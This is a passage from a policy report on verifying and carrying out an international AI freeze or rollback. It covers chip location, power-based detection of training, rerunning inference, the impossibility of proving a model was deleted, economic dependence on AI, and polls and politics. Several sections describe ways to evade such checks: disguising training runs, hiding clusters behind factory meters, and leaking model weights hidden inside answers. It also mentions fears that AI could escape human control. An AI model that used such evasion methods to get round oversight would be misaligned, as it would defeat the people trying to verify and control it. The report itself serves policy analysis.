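| Are they training or running models? | Inspectors on site, who can have the chips switched off if in doubt | Power meters that recognise training | Catching operators who disguise training; tests in real data centres |
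| Which model do they run? | Interviews and whistleblowers | Recording a data centre's traffic and rerunning samples of its work | Equipment that both sides trust; checks on small clusters |
| Has a model been deleted? | The owner's word, and spying | None | Any proof that no copy remains |

### What states could check now

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University, is one of the broadest assessments of whether AI agreements could be verified. It concludes that states could already verify many kinds of agreement, but mostly those to share knowledge, supply chips or pool resources for a joint project. Both a freeze and a rollback would need rules on what data centres compute, which the report concludes states cannot yet verify. It estimates that they could do so after about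 five years of serious effort, though rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to check.

The forecast is deliberately cautious about politics and technology. It assumes that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, and that better methods may quickly reduce the computing power a capability needs. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that. One proposed scheme would put monitoring devices in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse sensitive information without revealing it. But the forecast depends on governments building equipment that does not yet exist.

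*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a cheat who got past one would still face the others. In the three technical layers, security features inside chips could log what the chips do, network devices could copy the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

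Governments could start interviews and whistleblower programmes almost at once, but these work only if someone who knows about a violation reveals it. The technical layers could show much more, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. The proposal also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. That may be enough for a freeze, but in a rollback inspectors would also have to worry about the 20 or so H100s that can run a large open-weight model.

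### Finding the chips

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a test in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

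Sales records help investigators trace chips that satellites miss. Using public information, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It had confirmed the locations of about 15% of the total, because it looked only for the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be hard to hide.

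Chips could also report their own location. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says in *Compute Policy* that it has a design that would work on existing chips. For new chips, Barnett recommends a mechanism that disables the chip unless it can confirm its location, because an owner who wanted to hide a chip would otherwise turn the reporting off.

Electricity use could reveal much smaller clusters. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Few businesses use power that steadily. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, the power company compared readings from different parts of its network to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates there were about 4,000 such sites at the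 peak, and the company cut the theft by more than 80%.

Someone could disguise a cluster by putting it behind the electricity meter of a factory or another large user. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 H100s this way. Inspectors would not have to visit them all, because a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 131 hidden clusters to finish in two years. If inspectors visited a random 2.3% of the sites during that time, any one cluster would probably escape detection, but the chance that all 131 escaped would be 0.977¹³¹, or about 5%. This would take fewer than 3,000 visits a year, a tenth of what the US workplace safety agency already makes.

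By the same calculation, a rollback would be hard to verify, because someone who only wants to run an existing model needs just one cluster. For a 95% chance of finding it, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the sites, or about 112,000 a year.

Parshall assumes that nobody falsifies the electricity readings, that evaders use power from the grid, and that inspectors who visit the right site find the chips. The method could therefore help a government find a private group's chips on its own territory. It would be much less useful against another government, which could falsify the readings or build its own power supply.

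### Telling training from inference

Chips in ordinary training pause repeatedly to exchange results, so a data centre's power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference lacks this regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks the rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. The program needs only a meter on the building's power supply that takes at least two readings a second, and inspectors could fit one without having to trust the operator.

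In simulations, the program recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The researchers then tried eight disguises, and only one worked. It drastically varied the amount of work in each training step, which hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87% of these runs. Small models trained this way also needed roughly two to four times as much computation to reach the same quality.

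Nobody has yet shown that this program works on power readings from a real data centre. It would also flag other work with a similar pattern of power use. Kimpson and colleagues describe two other tests from 2026 that took measurements closer to the chips. In one, a probe around the processors' power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. In the other, readings from the chips' own sensors identified training with 98% accuracy, but when the researchers disguised the hardest cases, accuracy on those fell to between 43% and 87%.

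Even a perfect detector of training would miss some cheating. Developers now improve models partly by having them produce huge numbers of answers and training them on the results. Producing the answers is inference, so a country could do it openly in its declared data centres and train the model on a smaller, hidden set of chips.

### Checking which model is running

If a treaty allowed only approved models, inspectors would need to know what a data centre was computing as well as how much power it used. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check the computing by repeating some of it. Devices on the network record the data going into and out of the machines, in a form that the operator cannot later change. Inspectors choose records at random and rerun the work on a separate system with no outside connection. If the approved model produces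 a different answer from the one on record, the operator may have been running something else.

Random sampling reduces the amount of work inspectors have to rerun. If an unapproved model produced 1% of the answers, rerunning 300 randomly chosen answers would give inspectors a 95% chance of including at least one of that model's. An operator might leave some work out of the records, so inspectors would also compare the recorded work with the amount implied by the chips' power use.

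The same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, partly because of tiny rounding differences, which complicates verification. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this. Trust in the equipment is a harder problem. Inspectors who could read everything might steal the company's methods or its customers' data, and an operator who supplied the checking equipment might rig it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a calculation is correct without revealing the data, might eventually solve this, but they are a fallback in this design until they become more practical.

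### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

INF inspectors could confirm that a missile was gone by watching the other side destroy it, but watching a company erase a model file would not show whether other copies exist. Training leaves many copies of a model. Each is about a terabyte, so an employee could carry one out of the building on a portable drive.

Even complete records of the training run would not show that no copy of the weights remained. Barnett notes that someone might reconstruct the weights from physical signals given off by the hardware, and this would be easier for the developer than for an outsider because the developer controls the machines. Monitoring the developer afterwards might not be enough either, because someone could have taken a copy before the monitoring began.

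Nuclear inspectors can compare the uranium a country produced with the uranium they find, as they did in South Africa. If some is missing, they know how much to look for. Copying an AI model's files uses up nothing measurable, so inspectors would have no total to check against.

Promises to delete future models might be more credible if inspectors watched the models from the start. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would keep advanced models in data centres with connections so slow that copying out the weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage drives. At 10 kilobits a second, for example, a terabyte would take about 25 years. But a popular AI service sends out data much faster than that. A million people each receiving 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, would receive a terabyte in about an hour and a half. Inspectors would therefore have to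 make sure that nobody was hiding pieces of the weights in the answers.

Proposals concentrate on preventing dangerous models instead of withdrawing them, in large part because deletion is so hard to verify. Inspectors usually have months to notice a forbidden training run, but once the run is over, a single hidden file is enough to preserve the model. Barnett concludes that it would be far less costly never to train such a model. For models that already exist, the best available substitute for proof of deletion is to check that no chips are running them, but inspectors can only check the chips they have found.

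### What the missing chips could do

Plan A estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. According to Alexander, the two countries would start with the giant data centres and trace other chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Plan A also estimates how much computing power China could secretly divert if it started a year before the deal, with an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total. The 1.5% of chips left unlocated is close to the pessimistic end of that range.

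The estimate depends heavily on cooperation. Public information identifies the owners of only about 78% of the chips. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's stock, twice the share that Plan A predicts will stay missing. China's government could probably find many of these chips, but only if it wanted to.

Even a missing 1.5% would be a lot of computing power. The total stock at the end of 2025 was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of that is 300,000 chips. In training, each chip could perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or more with less precise arithmetic. If someone gathered them in one place, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. Nvidia's expected output would bring the stock to at least 43 million by the end of 2026. The missing 1.5% would then be about 645,000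 chips, which could do the same work in four and a half days.

A secret project could not easily hide 300,000 H100s in one building. They would draw at least 300 megawatts, about 30 times the level at which satellites can reliably detect a site. To keep each site below that level, a government would need at least 30 sites, and splitting the training among them would probably slow it down.

According to Alexander, Plan A predicts that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The project would have to overtake the AI that everyone else was allowed to use, which would take more than training one large model. In one version of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029. The declared data centres have about 200 million and use half of them for AI research, so the hidden project has about 1/200 as much computing power for research. It would also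 struggle to get new chips. If 5 to 10% failed each year without being replaced, a stock of 300,000 would shrink to between 105,000 and 180,000 in ten years.

The plan also slows the search for better training methods, since a hidden project could copy a method more easily than it could acquire chips. This is the weakest part of the estimate. In the online comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one critic argues that researchers will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another commenter thinks this unlikely, arguing that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing power. More than a decade is plausible for a deal made before AI can do most AI research, but it is too optimistic to rely on for a later deal, because the hidden project could start with thousands of capable AI researchers.

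Under Plan A, a hidden project stays weak because everyone else has better AI and far more chips, so the estimate does not apply to a rollback. After a rollback, a hidden project with 300,000 chips could run 15,000 copies of a saved model the size of Kimi K3, at about 20 H100s per copy, while the countries that complied would have only weaker AI.

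## How far the economy depends on AI, and what could replace it

A general rollback would leave people with weaker AI than they have now, or with none. People depend on a technology to the extent that they would still be worse off without it after they had time to adjust. Hundreds of millions of people use AI, but that doesn't show how much they depend on it. Almost all the world's petrol once contained lead, yet drivers lost little when refineries stopped adding it. People can also depend on something they rarely use, as a hospital does on a backup generator that it could not safely give up.

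The loss from withdrawing a technology is usually largest at first, while people are still looking for alternatives. A few hours or days without AI therefore mostly show how disruptive a withdrawal would be, not how large the loss would be a year later. The disruption still matters, because a government may reverse the withdrawal before people have adjusted.

### What the usual figures measure

Most published figures count users or money. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to an OpenAI figure cited in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had hundreds of millions two years later, and cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which three quarters of knowledge workers already used language models in their jobs. These figures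 don't distinguish people who would be nearly as happy with a search engine from people who could no longer do their jobs without AI.

Investment figures show how much buyers hope to earn from AI rather than how much their customers would lose without it. Nvidia's expected output of AI chips for 2026, for example, is worth more than $200 billion. The share of work done by AI does not measure dependence either. If AI writes most of a company's code, how much the company would lose without AI depends on how quickly its programmers could write that code themselves.

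Comparisons between workers with and without AI help estimate how much output depends on it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most. If removing the assistant reversed this gain, output per hour would fall by 13% (1 − 1/1.15), and the employer would need 15% more working hours to resolve the same number of issues.

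The gain can be much smaller. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which customer service agents who used an AI assistant identified the customer's problem 27.6% faster, but their conversations were only 4.1% shorter. Customers were happier with the service but just as likely to get in touch again within three days, so the assistant apparently did not solve more of their problems.

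*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) cites a field experiment in which programmers completed about 26% more tasks with GitHub Copilot. Reversing that gain would cut their output by about 21%. Copilot then suggested the next few lines of code, but AI agents now carry out whole tasks, so output would probably fall further today. In science, a rollback would slow the production of new results but leave existing ones in place, since a proof remains valid without the model that found it.

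These calculations assume that removing AI would exactly reverse the effects of introducing it, which may not be true. Wu (2026) points out in *AIDA*, a study of AI outages, that some of Brynjolfsson's agents kept their faster pace when the assistant stopped working. They had apparently learned from it over several months of use. Other workers may have forgotten how to do what AI now does for them, and would be slower than they were before they had it.

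### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded. The ban let economists compare Italian programmers with those in nearby countries who kept their access. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months and far fewer people relied on it than do today.

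*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the best-known study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, came out within weeks of it. The study covered over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Broader measures of their output showed no clear change.

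Many Italians quickly got around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day. Use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the week. The two economists suggested that programmers had lost time mostly setting up such tools.

They later replaced this paper with a larger one that covered more than 36,000 users and found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes these programmers proposed. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before but resolved fewer bugs and other issues on their projects. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023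 and that beginners did not notice, though it may also simply have distracted them.

Bonabi and colleagues followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal through all four weeks of the ban and reached a different conclusion. Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4%, and their use of programming languages that were new to them fell by 8.4%. In this study, less experienced programmers' output benefited most from ChatGPT. The researchers argue that a few days is too short to show the effect on software projects, which go through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing.

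The four-week result is a better guide to dependence, but the ban removed only one chatbot. Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, and anyone with a virtual private network could reach ChatGPT. Programmers would probably lose much more than 6.4% today if governments withdrew all such tools.

### Work during outages

Outages provide more recent evidence. Wu collected 5,868 incidents at 30 AI providers from January 2025 to October 2026 and compared them with records of automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The trading records show when someone releases a new trading program and when existing programs trade.

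| Time since an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic | Accounts releasing a new trading program, compared with normal |
|---|---|
| Same day | 33% fewer |
| One day later | 18% fewer |
| Two days later | 34% fewer |
| Three days later | 23% more |

Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, though the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 30%. The same accounts released other kinds of program at close to the normal rate, which makes it less likely that something unrelated to AI caused the drop. The two main kinds of trading program already running carried on as usual. They have to act within milliseconds, but a request to a language model takes seconds.

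Someone who loses access to AI keeps the software it helped to write. The loss grows as that software needs repairs and improvements. But a product that sends every customer's question to a language model would stop working at once.

Other researchers have found that ChatGPT outages affect stock trading. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong) describes a study of eight outages between February and August 2023, which lasted about two hours on average. Trading volume on US exchanges fell by roughly 10%, but only after about half an hour. This delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to understand news rather than to place orders. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) reports that trading volume among small private investors fell by 5.6% during outages. These declines show that investors were using ChatGPT, but not that they needed it, since someone who trades two hours later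 may lose nothing.

People also behave differently when they expect a service to come back. Oh and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to go without language models for four working days. Several put tasks off until the study ended or accepted lower standards, and one stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. If the withdrawal had been permanent, they could not have waited for the models to return, but they would have had more reason to learn to do the work themselves or find other tools. An outage can therefore make people look less dependent than they are, because they can make up the work later, or more dependent, because they have no time to adjust.

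The participants also noticed benefits. They understood their work better when they had to reason it through, felt the results were more their own, and in a few cases got better help from other people than from a chatbot. The study had only ten volunteers and no comparison group, so it can't show how common any of this is.

### Replacing one model with another

President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, Anthropic's model, because it had already built Claude into military systems. He ordered most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI at once, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the two sides could not agree. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the ban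 to the Pentagon's contractors.

Claude was the first AI model that the military had allowed on its classified networks, and many staff thought it better than the alternatives. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. The software company Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, a system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, because its developers had built some of it with Claude. The head of one military contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff deliberately delayed the change, and an official at another federal agency was counting on a settlement before the deadline.

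The Pentagon moved faster than the contractor had predicted. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, about a month after the original deadline. An appeals court upheld the ban the same month (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). But the Pentagon was also introducing other leading models that developers had adapted for military use, so it had changed suppliers and still relied on AI. The staff who went back to Excel are better evidence of what working without AI would be like.

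*Total Recall*, a commentary by the research firm Forrester on the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, advises companies to test a fallback model in advance and to design their software so they can switch providers. This takes work, because a prompt or procedure that suits one model may not suit another.

Users may also value something that a better model lacks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some had come to treat it as a companion. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The company withdrew it again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The number of people who depended on GPT-4o was evidently small compared with the protest, but the protest was enough to reverse the first withdrawal.

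### What could take AI's place

Someone who loses access to an AI model could turn to another provider's model, an older model, narrow software or human labour. Narrow software means a program for one job, such as translating text or filtering spam. The options left would depend on how much governments withdraw.

| What governments withdraw | Another provider's model | An older model | Narrow software | Human labour |
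|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model (level 1) | Usually a good substitute after some rework | Often good enough | Seldom necessary | Seldom necessary |
| One capability, from every provider (level 2) | Only for other tasks | Only if it lacks the capability | Sometimes | Yes, from specialists, but slower |
| General capability (level 3) | No, unless it is equally weak | Yes, if the rollback is partial | For common, well-defined tasks | For most tasks, at a much higher cost |

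At level 2, the people who most need a substitute may be those who used the capability for good. If governments removed AI's ability to find security flaws, for example, the people who protect computer systems would have to go back to conventional scanning programs and human testers.

Narrow software can be better than general AI at its own task, but someone has to build a separate program for each task. That is worthwhile for translation or fraud detection, which millions of people need. Nobody would build a program to compare two particular contracts or tidy one department's spreadsheet. General AI is useful partly because it does such small jobs without anyone planning for them.

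People did nearly all this work until a few years ago, so human labour is the most complete substitute, but it is expensive. An employer might need 15% more working hours to replace AI that only assists workers, as in Brynjolfsson's study. If AI answers customers by itself, the employer would have to hire and train people to take over those conversations.

The substitutes for lead and CFCs were much easier to accept, because they did the same job without the harmful ingredient at modest extra cost. With AI, the harmful ability and the useful one are often the same. A model that can find flaws in a program to repair them can also find them for an attacker.

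A substitute for general AI would have to do most of what people use AI for, affordably and without the abilities that led governments to withdraw it. A weaker general model comes closest. It would work well if most everyday tasks needed much less capability than the dangerous ones, which is plausible for drafting letters but less so for advanced programming or biology. No one has measured how much of AI's economic value would remain if models were limited to capabilities that governments considered safe.

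### Going back to last year's models

If governments returned the world to last year's models, people might lose only what they had gained since then. Suppose AI now adds 3% to a country's output and added 2% a year ago. Going back would reduce output by about 1%, and the economy functioned well last year. The loss could be even smaller if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology, because most would not yet have made much use of the newest models.

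This is a good argument for acting soon after a dangerous model appears. It weakens as people come to rely on the model, because restoring last year's software does not undo the changes in the economy since then.

Workers may have lost skills in the meantime. MIT (2026) reports early evidence that people who do a task with generative AI may not remember how they did it. All ten participants in the South Korean study believed that language models had held back their skills, and a junior programmer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Last year's models would still help with much of this work, so lost skills would matter only for tasks that need the newer models. They would matter far more if governments withdrew AI altogether.

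If AI were rolled back to last year's models, an employer that had replaced staff with a newer model would have last year's technology but fewer people than it had then. Recruiting and training replacements could take months. The replacements would also be inexperienced, and inexperienced workers benefited most from AI in Brynjolfsson's study. Last year's model might also be unable to maintain software that this year's model had written.

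A rollback could leave security worse than it was a year ago. Attackers and defenders both had that year's models then, but after a rollback some attackers would still have copies of newer ones. Governments could let selected defenders keep the newer models too, much as Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations. But each exception would give thieves another place to steal the model from, and small organisations outside the group would still be exposed.

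Debts would cause a different kind of loss. Barnett points out that companies are making large investments, such as new data centres, on the assumption that AI will keep improving. A company that has borrowed against next year's expected sales may be unable to repay the loan if its sales fall back to last year's level, even though it was sound last year. If many such companies failed together, lenders and suppliers could lose money even if they never used AI. New owners could buy the buildings and chips cheaply, so they would gain part of what the investors lost. Oil refiners had no comparable problem when leaded petrol was withdrawn, because they went on selling unleaded petrol.

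### Whether a freeze avoids the problem

A freeze avoids most of these losses, because people keep the AI they already have. Nobody has to relearn old skills or rehire dismissed staff, and defenders keep models about as good as the attackers' unless someone breaks the freeze. This is partly why Barnett would let existing models keep running.

However, the debts would still be a problem. A freeze, like a rollback, would disappoint investors who had counted on better models. But under a freeze, AI companies would keep their current customers, and their sales could still grow as more businesses adopted existing models, so fewer companies would be likely to fail than after a rollback.

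That continued adoption would also make a later rollback more expensive. During a long freeze, companies would have time to redesign their work around existing models, lay off more staff and stop training people in the skills that AI had replaced. A government that chose a freeze to postpone deciding on a rollback would therefore have to keep the alternatives working. It could require hospitals, power companies and other essential services to practise working without AI, much as Forrester advises companies to test a fallback model before they need it.

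## Whether governments and the public see the same harm

For a rollback to happen, the people able to carry it out would have to agree on what causes the harm and accept withdrawal as the remedy; widespread worry about AI would not be enough. Two governments might both fear AI-designed weapons, for example, but one might want open-weight models withdrawn while the other only wanted better controls on laboratories. In the United States, much of the public, the heads of the largest AI companies and many members of Congress now want AI slowed or more tightly regulated, but hardly any of them propose taking away the AI that people already use.

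### What the public wants

The wording of a question can change a poll's result a good deal, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American surveys. In all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

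Pollsters have also asked how fast AI should be developed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center, which draws respondents from a randomly recruited panel. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered people four policies to choose from. Two earlier surveys asked about a pause: Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and one by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

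| Source | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026, margin of error 2.9 points | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Which of four options should AI companies follow? | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
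| Verasight | 1,509 US adults, July–August 2025 | Do you support a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place? | 67% in favour, 16% opposed |
| Future of Life Institute | US adults, published October 2025 | Do you support an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | Just under two thirds in favour |

Fewer people choose to stop AI when they can choose to slow it down instead. Two thirds favoured the pause described in Verasight's poll, but fewer than a third chose the option of stopping AI in Quinnipiac's. The polls were a year apart and worded differently, so the comparison is rough. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on another poll from September 2026, also concludes that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

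None of the questions in the table is about removal. Someone who wants the next model delayed may be content with the current one, and many worried people are also users. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, although majorities think AI is advancing too quickly. To measure support for a rollback, a pollster would have to ask people whether they would give up a service they use, and what they would expect in return. The closest result comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, which found that voters want the most powerful AI built only if people can shut it down. Those voters want withdrawal to remain possible, but they may not want anything withdrawn now.

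Few Americans treat AI as a political priority, even if they fear it could cause human extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which leaves only about 2% who did both. That share may have risen since then, because there were more warnings in the summer and autumn. But on these numbers, a politician has good reason to support independent safety standards, which 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents favoured even if they slowed development, and much less reason to take away something voters use.

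People also disagree about the cause of the danger. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. If misuse is the main danger, a government can leave general models alone and ban particular uses, as the European Union did with nudification apps. If the systems might escape control, banning uses would not help much. Harm to workers is a separate concern. About eight in ten adults want the government to give high priority to protecting workers, roughly as many as want it to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

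Democrats and Republicans differ less on AI policy than on how serious they think the risk is. The AI Policy Institute describes the partisan differences in its poll as negligible. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats consider the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Both findings could be right, since someone who is only mildly worried gives up nothing by supporting safety standards. A rollback would require people to give up much more, so the difference in how seriously they take the risk would matter more.

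Opinion also varies between countries. In Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans say AI's effect on society today is negative and 10% say it is positive, while most call it mixed. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which surveyed 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes a similar Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid of the future. The countries where the public is most worried may therefore be among those that would lose most from a rollback. They would also have to persuade countries where many people see AI as an opportunity they have only begun to use.

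### Company leaders and Congress

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatures on the first day, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories want the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". People can therefore sign without agreeing that AI development should slow down now. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI supported the idea and said the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

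In September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

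These proposals mainly concern models that developers have not yet built or released. Amodei also worries about authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States, and Willison quotes him as saying that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Without such a ban, a capability that Anthropic withdrew could return within months in a model anyone can download.

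David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. His suspicion is reasonable, but the danger could still be real. DuPont also stood to gain from limits on CFCs, and CFCs really were destroying the ozone layer. Warnings from company leaders may still be a poor way to create agreement, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those leaders.

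Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Some Democrats want one, including Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wants to "pump the brakes" until there are mandatory safeguards and a testing system, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do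 unintended harm to others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

None of these proposals is law. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, several times as long as open-weight models usually take to match a new capability. A power to block dangerous models might allow the government to withdraw one already in use, but none of the three proposals is a plan to reduce the AI available to the public.

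### What Chinese officials have said

China accepted in principle that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm when it signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, alongside the United States and other countries. A year later, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covered only that use, and neither country had to give up a system it relied on.

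Chinese officials have since put much of their effort into creating a new international body. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025 and warned that a few countries and companies could monopolise the technology. In 2026 China's top diplomat said Beijing was "accelerating the establishment" of such an organisation, according to Semafor. Chinese leaders may be willing to discuss the dangers of AI, but they also see being shut out of AI as a harm, and they might think a rollback based on chips would shut China out.

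Kokotajlo, who leads the group that wrote Plan A, knows that an agreement between the two countries is far off. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* lists a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles the group faces. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending the right policy to people who would probably not listen.

### Why AI is a harder case than ozone

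Scientists could measure the loss of ozone and trace it to chlorine from CFCs while there was still time to act. The largest harm feared from AI, human extinction, has not happened, and nobody would be left to act on the evidence if it did. Researchers can test models for dangerous abilities and study smaller incidents, but neither shows how likely a catastrophe is.

Experts disagree widely about how likely advanced AI is to lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 38% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more. AI has improved greatly since then, but MIRI's researchers still disagree sharply with sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor. New incidents may not settle the disagreement, because someone who already expects AI to escape human control will take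 a misbehaving agent as an early sign of it, while someone who doesn't may see a security failure that engineers can fix.

Governments acted on CFCs before the proof was complete, but nobody had to give up refrigeration. With AI, the same models produce the benefits and the dangers, and the public has high hopes for them. CBS News found optimism about AI's contribution to science, and fears about jobs and about models acting on their own.

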